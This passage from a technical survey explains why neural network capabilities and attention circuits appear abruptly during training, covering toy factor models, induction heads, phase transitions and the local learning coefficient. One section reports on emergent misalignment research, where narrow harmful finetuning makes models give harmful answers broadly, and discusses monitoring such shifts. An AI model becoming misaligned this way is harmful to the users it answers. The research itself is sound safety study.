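The total loss usually falls smoothly during training, even if networks learn many things suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language modelling consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which a network learns abruptly. The loss curve would then look smooth because it is the sum of many small drops at different times.

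Suppose a model suddenly learns to continue numbered lists, and its loss on the one token in 10,000 that does this drops from 3 nats to 0.5. Its average loss falls by 0.00025 nats, too little to notice. Now suppose the most useful skill applies to some share of tokens, the second to a quarter of that share, the third to a ninth, and the kth to 1/k² of it. If the network learns the skills in this order and each reduces the loss on its tokens by the same amount, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to about 1/n. After 1,000 skills, the next one removes about a thousandth of that remaining loss. More generally, if the shares fall as 1/k^(1+α), the remaining loss falls as about 1/n^α, the kind of power law researchers observe when they scale up models.

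The model shows that skills learned abruptly can add up to a smooth total curve, but so can skills that improve gradually, so telling the two apart requires measuring individual skills. Michaud's team had identified continuing a numbered list as one such skill in Pythia, and Baherwani and colleagues found that it appeared abruptly on their prompt.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for such events without choosing the skills in advance. They broke down the total loss and grouped individual examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. Some groups corresponded to recognizable skills and improved suddenly while the total loss stayed smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that with enough tasks, metrics and models, some apparent jumps will turn up by chance. A search over individual examples needs a safeguard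 against this, because there are far more of them than benchmark tasks.

Averaging over prompts or seeds hides jumps in the same way. If ten runs each jump from failure to success, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000 and so on, their average success rate rises in an almost straight line. This is the reverse of the mirage argument, in which a coarse metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

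### Runs that split into two groups

The random seed can affect whether a network learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

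Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Even if the chance of success rises smoothly with size, a model might fail at one size and succeed at the next, leading researchers to report a sudden ability. Using the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues found that some random seeds gave a sharp jump as the model grew, while others gave a nearly straight line.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of an answer, which is high if even one digit is badly wrong. The groups remained. They also found two groups in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to 80 different sets of random values and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU in the mix, most runs failed to answer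 in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all runs did roughly as well as guessing or better. At 10%, the runs' losses on MMLU questions also fell into two groups, while their losses on the training data formed a single peak.

These results concern model size and the mix of data, not when a run changes. Differences in timing can't fully explain why runs on the addition task form two groups. Runs that jump at different times would form two groups if they were all stopped halfway, but the team trained these models until they stopped improving on the training data, and some had settled on a solution that doesn't extend to longer numbers.

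Question formation is a clearer example of two competing solutions. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. With six layers and training text that mostly favoured the correct rule, most runs learned it and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, while some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

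Data, model size and training settings can therefore leave it open whether a run will acquire a capability at all, as well as when.

### A sharp turn during misalignment finetuning

The clearest safety example is emergent misalignment, in which models finetuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect with a very small change to the model, which let them see what training was doing.

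Turner and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a rank-one adapter, which uses two vectors, a and b, to add b(a · x) to a layer's output when the layer's input is x. The product a · x determines the size of the change to the residual stream, and b determines its direction. During finetuning, b turned sharply over a short stretch of steps rather than moving steadily towards its final direction. They report that this turn coincided with an abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

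The behavioural half of this result is open to the sceptics' objection, because someone has to judge whether each answer is misaligned. Measuring a vector's direction requires no such judgement, so the turn in the vector shows that the change wasn't only in the scoring. The turn can still exaggerate the change, because an update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

The match in timing supports the view that the adapter's new direction causes the misalignment. But the turn, like the trait-space monitor described earlier, gives little or no warning of the change in behaviour. Ordinary finetuning also changes far more than two vectors, so a comparable turn would be harder to find there.

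### Which claims of suddenness hold up

The claim that large models acquire abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grow has the weakest support. Exact-match scoring, small test sets and a single training run at each model size can each make gradual change look sudden, and most published examples use at least one of them.

A much safer claim is that some attention patterns form within a small part of a training run and that capabilities depend on them. Chen's experiments support this for grammar in BERT, and Baherwani's for simple copying and pattern tasks in small Pythia models. In both cases, changing the attention also changed the capability, and neither result depends on an all-or-nothing score.

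It is less certain how short these windows are. In Pythia, 1,000 steps is 0.7% of the run. That looks sudden on a plot of the whole loss curve, but it might leave plenty of time for an automatic monitor that checks every ten steps. Showing that a network changes discontinuously in a stricter sense would require much denser checkpoints and a measurement scale that doesn't itself distort the shape of the curve.

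## Why attention components form suddenly (2023–2026)

Training changes every weight by a small amount at each step, so it isn't obvious why an attention pattern would form within a small part of a training run. Most explanations start from the fact that an attention component has several parts, each of little use until the others work. An induction head can't find the right position until a previous-token head has labelled it, and the label doesn't help with copying until an induction head reads it. While all the parts are undeveloped, strengthening any one of them does little to reduce the loss.

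### Two factors that are useless alone

The simplest model with this property has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product. Its loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is lowest when ab = 1. In 2013, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training dynamics of this kind of model for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix.

Gradient flow is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. It changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the slope:

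da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The rate for a is proportional to b, and the rate for b is proportional to a, so if both are small, both grow slowly. Let u stand for the product ab. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u). If a and b start at the same small value ε, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, u = 1 / (1 + (1/ε² − 1)e^(−2t)). It reaches one half at about t = ln(1/ε), so shrinking the starting numbers from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 doubles the wait from 4.6 to 9.2 time units. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81, or 2.2 time units, in both cases, because the ratio u/(1 − u) grows as e^(2t) and has to increase from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81.

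With ε = 0.01, training looks like this:

| Time | u | log₁₀ u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | −4.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | −3.13 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | −2.27 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | −1.41 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −0.64 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | −0.16 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | −0.03 | 0.002 |

By time 2, the loss has fallen by only 1%, but u has grown 54-fold. The logarithm of u rises by 0.87 per time unit throughout the plateau. A straight line through its values at times 1 and 2, extended forward, reaches zero at time 4.6, which is when u passes one half. Someone who could measure u could therefore predict the jump before the loss visibly falls.

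Doing this in a real network would require knowing what the factors a and b are. Both must also start small, because if b started at 1, a would grow immediately and there would be no plateau.

The number of factors also affects how sudden the rise is. With three equal factors and a loss of ½(1 − abc)², each factor at first grows like the weights in Barak's idealized network for sparse parity. If each factor starts at 0.01, the product takes 99 time units to reach one half, but only 2.0 to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. The logarithm of the product speeds up near the end of the plateau instead of climbing steadily as it does with two factors, so an internal measure of a three-part component could look almost as flat as the loss for much of the plateau.

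### An induction head reduced to a few numbers

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, looked for such factors in a transformer that forms an induction head. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that outputs a label. It reads eight items, each followed by its label, and then has to choose one of 32 possible labels for a ninth item that matches one of the eight. Most training sequences used new items with randomly assigned labels, so the network could solve them only by copying the matching item's label from the context.

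Accuracy rose in two stages. At first the network slowly learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then accuracy jumped to 100%. In all six seeds, the first layer's attention to the previous token and the second layer's attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with formulas containing only two trainable numbers. One, here called p, sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it. The other, m, sets how strongly the final item attends to a label when the item before that label matches the final item. This reduced network still learned abruptly and reproduced the training-data effects that Chan and colleagues had found.

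To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss with a third number, c, for how well the final MLP turns a copied label into the right prediction. With N pairs in the context and L labels in total, it is

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

where

- y = m e^p / (e^p + N)
- z = c(e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)
- z′ = c e^y / (e^y + 2N)

The fraction in y is the share of a label's attention that goes to the item before it, and y determines how much the final item attends to the correct label. The N − 1 term covers the wrong labels in the context, and the L − N term covers the labels absent from it.

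All three numbers start at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to m is proportional to c, and the slope with respect to p is proportional to both m and c, so neither m nor p can grow at first. Only c can, with an initial slope of (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or 0.044 for the values above. It grows because even a network that attends to everything equally can learn to prefer labels that are in the context. Once c is large enough, m and p grow quickly and the loss drops sharply. The drop is steeper than in the two-factor model because the numbers not only multiply each other but also appear inside exponentials.

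This account implies that the slow stage prepares the network for the jump. Reddy tested this with only eight labels, so that every label appeared in every context and the network gained nothing by preferring labels from the context. The initial slope of c is then zero. Only two of six seeds of the reduced network found the copying solution, and the other four settled on worse ones. The full network also became unreliable.

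The simplified loss is a plausible sketch of the circuit and was not derived from the full network. It leaves out the randomness of training and the noise from irrelevant items. Reddy also notes that many language models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, which might align the output with the labels from the start and make the slow stage unnecessary.

In this network, previous-token attention would have given no advance warning, because it appeared at the jump. But in Howe's small transformers, the previous-token head formed well before induction emerged. Part of the difference may come from his low threshold, which can count a head as formed when it has only begun to form. The tasks also differ, so whether one half of the circuit can be used to predict the other may depend on the training data.

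### Training with part of the circuit supplied

If a component forms late because its parts depend on each other, supplying some of the parts from the start should change how the rest are learned. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this with a method they call clamping, which replaces chosen activations with ideal values at every training step while gradient descent trains everything else. Unlike an ablation at a checkpoint, clamping shows which parts were delaying the learning of the others.

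They first tried the idea on a version of the factor model with three vectors. When all three had to be learned, the loss plateaued and then dropped. With one vector fixed at its final value, learning was faster but the plateau remained. With two fixed, the loss fell smoothly from the start. So a part that learns smoothly when everything else is supplied probably contains no hidden interacting parts.

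The real network had two attention layers with eight heads each. It saw two handwritten characters with labels and then had to label a third character, which matched one of the two. Its accuracy first stuck at 50%, as it chose between the two labels in the context, and then rose to 99.99%. The team concentrated on one second-layer head, which could learn the task alone, and clamped different steps of its circuit:

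| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Previous-token attention and what it copies | Matching in layer 2, copying the label | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Layer 1, matching in layer 2 | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
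| Layer 1 and copying the label | Matching in layer 2 | Nearly smooth |
| All of the attention to the right label | Copying the label | Smooth |

From these curves, Singh and colleagues identified three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly discussed the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Copying has no plateau of its own, but it affects when the whole circuit forms. Copying took longer to learn when the data had more possible labels, while matching took longer when it had more kinds of character.

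The similar curve in the second row shows that supplying previous-token attention ready-made hardly changed when the circuit formed. In this network, then, learning that pattern wasn't what delayed the other parts, which is a reason for caution when monitoring it. Baherwani's transplants in Pythia seem to suggest the opposite, since later attention patterns were enough to restore most of a capability. But those experiments began from the checkpoint just before the capability appeared, when the heads may already have learned to copy.

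Clamping also shows that a progress measure can improve suddenly even when the part it tracks isn't hard to learn. In the three-vector model, the team followed one vector through an ordinary run by computing what the loss would be if the other two were already perfect. This loss plateaued and then dropped, although the vector learns smoothly when the other two are clamped at their perfect values during training. In an ordinary run, the vector can't grow quickly until the other two have grown.

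The results depend on the clamping method. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer at its final weights from a finished run, learning was much faster if that run had started from the same random weights as the new network. The second layer has to read from the residual stream directions that the first layer writes to, and those directions depend on the starting weights. They therefore clamped activations instead of weights. Even so, their clamp on the first layer made the task somewhat easier, because it kept the current token and the previous one in separate vectors instead of adding them together.

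Real networks also form more than one induction circuit at once. After training, most of the eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing all the others had almost the same effect. Each head could learn the task when it was the only active head in its layer, but more slowly than all eight together. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network. Extra heads may therefore make the jump happen earlier, even though the trained network doesn't need them.

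### Stages with simpler solutions

In both tasks, the network had already learned to pick a label from the context during the plateau before the jump. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied intermediate solutions like this one in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, using a task where they could calculate the best possible prediction at each level of sophistication.

Every training sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context. There are three natural strategies:

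- Uniform prediction gives every symbol the same probability.
- Unigram prediction counts how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence.
- Bigram prediction counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

If symbol i has appeared n times with a successor, and symbol j followed it c of those times, the bigram estimate for j is (c + 1)/(n + k), where k is the number of possible symbols. Suppose there are three symbols and the current one has appeared four times before, followed three times by the first symbol and once by the third. The estimates for the three symbols are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. An induction head can calculate these estimates by spreading its attention evenly over the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current symbol, which is why the team calls it a statistical induction head.

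A two-layer transformer moved quickly from uniform to unigram prediction, stayed there for a long time and then moved rapidly to bigram prediction. A one-layer transformer never got past unigram prediction. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages, from uniform to trigram prediction.

To find out whether the unigram stage helps, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which all symbols are equally common overall, so counting them gives no information. These networks learned bigram prediction much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The simpler unigram solution therefore seems to have delayed the bigram solution. The researchers state this cautiously, since changing the data could also affect learning in other ways.

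By contrast, Reddy found that removing the simpler solution made the better one less reliable. The two results are compatible if the effect of a simpler solution depends on whether it builds something the final circuit needs. Picking any label from the context trains the output stage, which the induction circuit later uses. Counting symbols encourages the first layer to pass on the current token, whereas the induction circuit needs it to pass on the previous one.

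A simplified model gives some support for this reading. Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to one matrix for matching symbols in the second layer and one list of weights that sets how far back the first layer looks. They calculated the first two steps of gradient descent for chains with two symbols. The first step moves the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but it moves the first layer mostly towards looking at the current token. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only at the second step, when the second layer is partly in place.

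The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour tokens an odd number of places back (one, three, five and so on), although only the previous token is useful. The same alternating pattern appeared in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, so the theory identified an early sign of the drop that was not obvious.

The simplified model leaves out softmax, and the proof that it can reach the bigram solution in two steps relies on switching to specially chosen training data for the second step. When trained, the model also spends little or no time at the unigram stage, so it is better at explaining the order in which the layers develop than the length of the plateau.

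### A different circuit for each stage

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task that copying can't solve. The task had three sets of rules, which labelled the same items differently. The network was given four items labelled under one set, and had to work out which set applied to label a new item.

Its accuracy had three plateaus, and the attention patterns changed at each boundary:

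| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Final item attends to itself | Final item attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | Final item attends to the labels | Final item attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Final item attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the network ignores the context and guesses among the answers it has memorized for the item, so it is right about one time in three. In phase 3, the first layer joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the network can identify the rules from the pairs.

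Phase 2 is less obvious, because the network uses the labels in the context but not which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two sets of rules and K items, each with its own label, so the final item has two candidate labels. If the wrong candidate appears in the context, it must belong to another item, so the network can rule it out. With four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise, the network picks at random and is correct half the time, so the expected accuracy is ½ + 2/(K − 1), which is 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the phase 2 circuit matched these values almost exactly.

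The formula also suggests when training will skip a stage. With many items, reading the labels alone is barely more accurate than guessing, and in the original task with 128 or 256 items, the networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With only one set of rules, there was a single jump. A training run therefore has a visible plateau only where a partial solution improves accuracy enough for the network to learn it.

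When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly. One head kept using memorized answers while the other developed towards the full solution. Around step 30,000, the second head had the phase 2 attention pattern, but the accuracy curve didn't show this. The evidence from large models is much weaker. In GPT-2 XL, attention from labels to their examples was stronger in early layers and attention to labels was stronger in later layers, as in phase 3. But the team averaged over all heads in each layer and looked only at the finished model, so the comparison doesn't show how the pattern formed.

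### Equations for the growth of attention heads

The factor model explains a jump by assuming what the parts are. Several theories from 2026 instead start from the equations of an attention layer and calculate which parts grow first.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, did this for the very start of training on natural text. They analysed attention-only transformers of any fixed depth, with very small starting weights, and kept only the largest term in each update. After s steps with a learning rate η, the weights are approximately

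- output matrix: sη × a table of which tokens follow which
- value matrices: (s²/2)η² × a table that also includes which tokens appear earlier in the same text
- attention matrices: (s⁴/8)η⁴ × a table of how well each token predicts what follows another

The last two are approximations for more than a few steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the output weights, quadruples the value weights and multiplies the attention weights by 16. The attention weights grow last because their gradient depends on the value and output weights, which must grow first. This is the factor model derived from the network's equations.

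For a three-layer model reading 200-token texts with a learning rate of 0.005, the proof covers only about the first five training steps. Im and colleagues found that the predictions remained useful for much longer. They trained such a model on simple children's stories at a learning rate of 0.05, and after 100 passes through the data, every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its prediction (1 is a perfect match). By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity ignores size, however, so this result supports the predicted tables but not the predicted rates of growth. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the learned associations also resembled the predicted ones early in training, then drifted away, starting in the earlier layers.

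To first approximation, the theory predicts the same weights in every layer. An induction circuit needs two layers that do different jobs, so it can form only after this approximation has broken down. The theory therefore describes only the period before the jump.

In the preprint *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) solved a model in which heads do come to differ. The network reads a sequence of random vectors and has to pick out the one that contains a hidden signal. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions. Each head has one trainable vector, attends to the inputs that resemble that vector, and passes them on unchanged. The network's answer is the average of the heads' outputs.

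When the vectors have very high dimension D, the training process reduces to a few equations for how closely each head aligns with each direction. At first, all the heads move together towards the average signal, which takes an amount of time that doesn't depend on D. They begin to differ later, at a time proportional to ln D. In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the average signal at about time 1 and to specialize at about time 10. When the other directions differ in strength, the heads learn them one after another.

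The two-factor model gives a simple reason for the logarithm. In a space of D dimensions, a random vector has an overlap of about 1/√D with any given direction, which is 0.01 for D = 10,000. This overlap acts as ε, so the wait of ln(1/ε) is ½ ln D. The exact time differs between runs because it depends on each head's initial overlap. To match a particular simulation, Sagitova and colleagues had to start their equations from the overlaps they measured in it. In principle, the initial weights could therefore help predict when a particular run will change, but this would require knowing the hidden directions in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

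This model lacks much of what makes attention useful. It has one layer, its queries don't depend on the text, and its heads don't learn what to copy. The proof also assumes that the average signal and the starting weights are small, although simulations behaved the same way with larger values. The proof shows that heads can specialize in sudden stages even when no other layer has to develop first, because each head's progress in a new direction depends on how far it has already moved.

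### Jumps in time and jumps in the amount of data

All of these models describe continuous change over training time. In the two-factor model, u is a smooth function of time for any ε above zero. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 48% as long as the wait when ε = 0.01, and 24% as long when ε = 0.0001. The curve becomes a step only in the limit of infinitely small starting weights. Any run with positive ε also reaches the same end point, u = 1, if training lasts long enough.

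A different kind of jump can appear when researchers compare many networks, each trained to completion on a dataset of a different size. Lavie and colleagues analysed this case in a preprint. Their network has a single attention head and has to output the previous token at every position, which is the first half of an induction circuit.

They used a Bayesian method to calculate how probable each attention pattern is, given the network's starting assumptions and P training sequences, instead of following gradient descent. They reduced the pattern to two numbers, one for uniform attention to the whole sequence and one for attention to the previous token. The most probable pair of values depends on P.

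With ordinary softmax attention, the favoured pattern switched abruptly from nearly uniform attention to previous-token attention at a dataset size of about P = 300, and the loss dropped sharply at the same size. The calculation gives two competing patterns near this point, and the switch happens when the second becomes better than the first. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes. Sampling from the Bayesian distribution confirmed the transition, as did training networks in the usual way with Adam, a standard optimizer.

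The result was different for linear attention, a variant without softmax that theorists often use because it is easier to analyse. Uniform attention appeared with only a small amount of data. This was a second-order transition, in which the favoured value starts to change at a definite point but doesn't jump. Previous-token attention then appeared gradually as P increased. In this model, the abruptness therefore comes from softmax, and theories based on linear attention may make the formation of heads look smoother than it is.

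To make the problem solvable, Lavie and colleagues used independent random tokens and a very wide network trained directly on the copying task. A language model is instead trained to predict text, and it learns previous-token attention only because this helps with prediction. The calculation also shows which pattern the data favour, but not whether an optimizer will reach it or how long that will take.

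The stages that Lavie and colleagues found as the dataset grows resemble those that Edelman and colleagues saw during training, with uniform attention corresponding to unigram prediction. But a sudden change as the dataset grows and a sudden change during training don't imply each other. The two-factor model changes suddenly during training even though it has no dataset, and a network with more than enough data for previous-token attention could still learn it slowly. Grokking involves both dataset size and training time, since Varma's critical dataset size determines whether the network ends up generalizing, which happens only after a long delay in training.

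Language models usually see new text at every step, so training time and the amount of data increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. As Lavie and colleagues point out, even an exact formula for how long a head takes to form can't show whether a true phase transition is involved. To find out, someone would have to train separate models on fixed datasets of different sizes until each stopped improving, which nobody has done for induction heads in large models.

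The distinction affects how much a developer can learn from small trial runs. If a capability appears suddenly during training but doesn't require more data, a longer trial on the same data will eventually reveal it, and its parts may already be growing during the plateau. If it appears only above a certain amount of data, a trial just below that amount could run to completion with almost no sign of it.

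## Detecting stages from the shape of the loss landscape (2023–2026)

Prefix-matching scores and restricted loss can reveal a circuit as it forms, but only if researchers already know what to look for. Since 2023, researchers, many at the research organization Timaeus, have looked for a signal that doesn't require this knowledge. They measure how freely a network's weights can change before its loss rises, and treat a change in this freedom as a sign that the network is reorganizing.

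### Flat directions and volume

Many different weight settings compute the same function. In the two-factor model with loss ½(1 − ab)², the loss is zero whenever the product of a and b is 1, as with a = 1 and b = 1, or a = 2 and b = ½. These solutions form a curve, and moving along it leaves the loss unchanged. Large networks have far more ways to change their weights without changing the loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, is a theory of statistical models with this property.

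The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. Near a minimum, the loss may rise quickly in some directions, slowly in others and not at all in the rest. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarizes this in one number. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most ε above its value at the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed the LLC as a measure of a neural network's complexity.

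With a single weight w, the volume is just a width, so two cases are easy to work out. If the loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1, a width of 0.2. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter shows how fast each width shrinks:

| Loss | Width with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Width with loss below 10⁻⁸ | Width shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
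|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 = 10,000^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 = 10,000^(1/4) | 1/4 |

When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the LLC is the sum of the terms' contributions, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has an LLC of ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. The two-factor model has an LLC of ½ at its solutions, because only one of its two directions changes the loss.

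The LLC is better understood as a count of the directions that the data constrain, in which loosely constrained directions count for less, than as a measure of a valley's steepness. A loss of 100w² gives a valley ten times narrower than w² does, but the LLC is ½ for both because, as the permitted loss falls, both widths shrink by the same factor. The second derivative can't replace the LLC, because it is zero both at the minimum of w⁴, where the weight is loosely constrained, and for a weight that does nothing. Halving the permitted loss divides the volume of good enough weights by 2^λ, where λ is the LLC, so it takes λ more bits to specify them.

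### Why the preferred solution can switch

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every region of weights after seeing n examples. Under certain technical conditions, the negative logarithm of a region's probability, its free energy, is approximately

n × loss + λ ln n

plus smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes complexity.

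Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.6 and an LLC of 5, while solution B fits better, with a loss of 0.5, but has an LLC of 15. Ignoring the smaller terms:

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0 | 119.1 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 600 | 392.0 | 396.0 | A, by about 50 to 1 |
| 700 | 452.8 | 448.3 | B, by about 90 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 634.5 | 603.6 | B, overwhelmingly |

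Neither solution changes as the data accumulate. The preference switches because the loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. Most of the switch happens between 600 and 700 examples. Lavie and colleagues calculated an abrupt change of this kind for previous-token attention.

Gradient descent, by contrast, follows a single path through the weights and never compares the probabilities of regions. The n in Watanabe's formula also counts examples rather than training steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore describe the link to ordinary training as an analogy in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The 2025 journal version replaces "Drives" with "and" in its title.

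The best support for the analogy comes from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. The switches in gradient training lowered the loss and raised the LLC. Watanabe's formula predicts a Bayesian switch of this kind at some number of examples, but the neglected terms make the prediction unreliable when that number is small.

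Like Lavie's calculation, Watanabe's formula doesn't show whether or when gradient training will reach the better solution. It also doesn't fully explain why the LLC sometimes falls during training, as Hoogland and colleagues observed in both networks they studied. A network could lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but why this would happen at a particular time in training is an open problem.

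### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling instead:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, w*, and measure the loss there.
2. Move the weights slightly. The gradient on a small batch of data pushes them towards lower loss, a restoring force pulls them back towards w*, and random noise pushes them in every direction.
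3. Record the loss and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps. Run several such chains from the same checkpoint.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by a constant, nβ.

The constant nβ also scales the gradient relative to the noise in step 2. If the landscape is very degenerate, the noise can move the weights far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

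The estimator gives the right answers in the two worked cases. When the loss is w² and the restoring force is weak, the chain visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. When the loss is w⁴, the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼.

This sampling procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). For their main language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, using batches of 100 texts. They set nβ to 100/ln 100, or about 21.7, so an average rise of one nat in the loss gives an estimated LLC of 21.7. They reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve over training smoother.

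### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while training two networks. One was a language model with two attention-only layers, eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. The other was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that did linear regression from examples in its context.

They expected a network to pause briefly between one reorganization and the next, so they looked for plateaus in the LLC. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or came close to it. Only then did they search for changes in the network that matched the resulting stages. For the language model, they found the following:

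| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

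At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible match to token-pair frequencies. The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests the network became simpler while its previous-token heads formed. The team suspected that an interaction between heads caused the fall but did not establish this.

The team looked for matching changes after drawing the stage boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. But most of the measures are obvious choices for a small language model, and several came from Olsson and colleagues. Four more runs with different seeds also went through LM1 to LM4, although the last stage split into more parts in three of the five runs. The evidence is still correlational, because the team did not test whether changing the LLC would make a circuit form sooner or later.

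The earliest sign of the induction circuit came from another measurement, the K-composition score, which measures how strongly one head's keys read from the directions in the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads began to connect in this way during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's output had clearly changed. Someone watching a new run would not know which heads to follow, but with eight heads in each layer there are only 64 pairs to check.

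The regression network shows why an unsupervised signal might be useful. Each of its sequences contained pairs (x, y) generated by one hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next y. It first learned to predict zero, the best answer that ignores the context, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to infer the rule. The LLC then declined until about step 320,000. During the decline, the network kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization module went to zero, so its answer came to depend on only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The average loss only improved during this period, but the falling LLC would have given an engineer a reason to inspect the network's internals.

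Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC in the regression network with two simpler measures of curvature, the sum and the maximum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). These two measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, probably because the steepest directions dominate both.

### Coefficients for single heads

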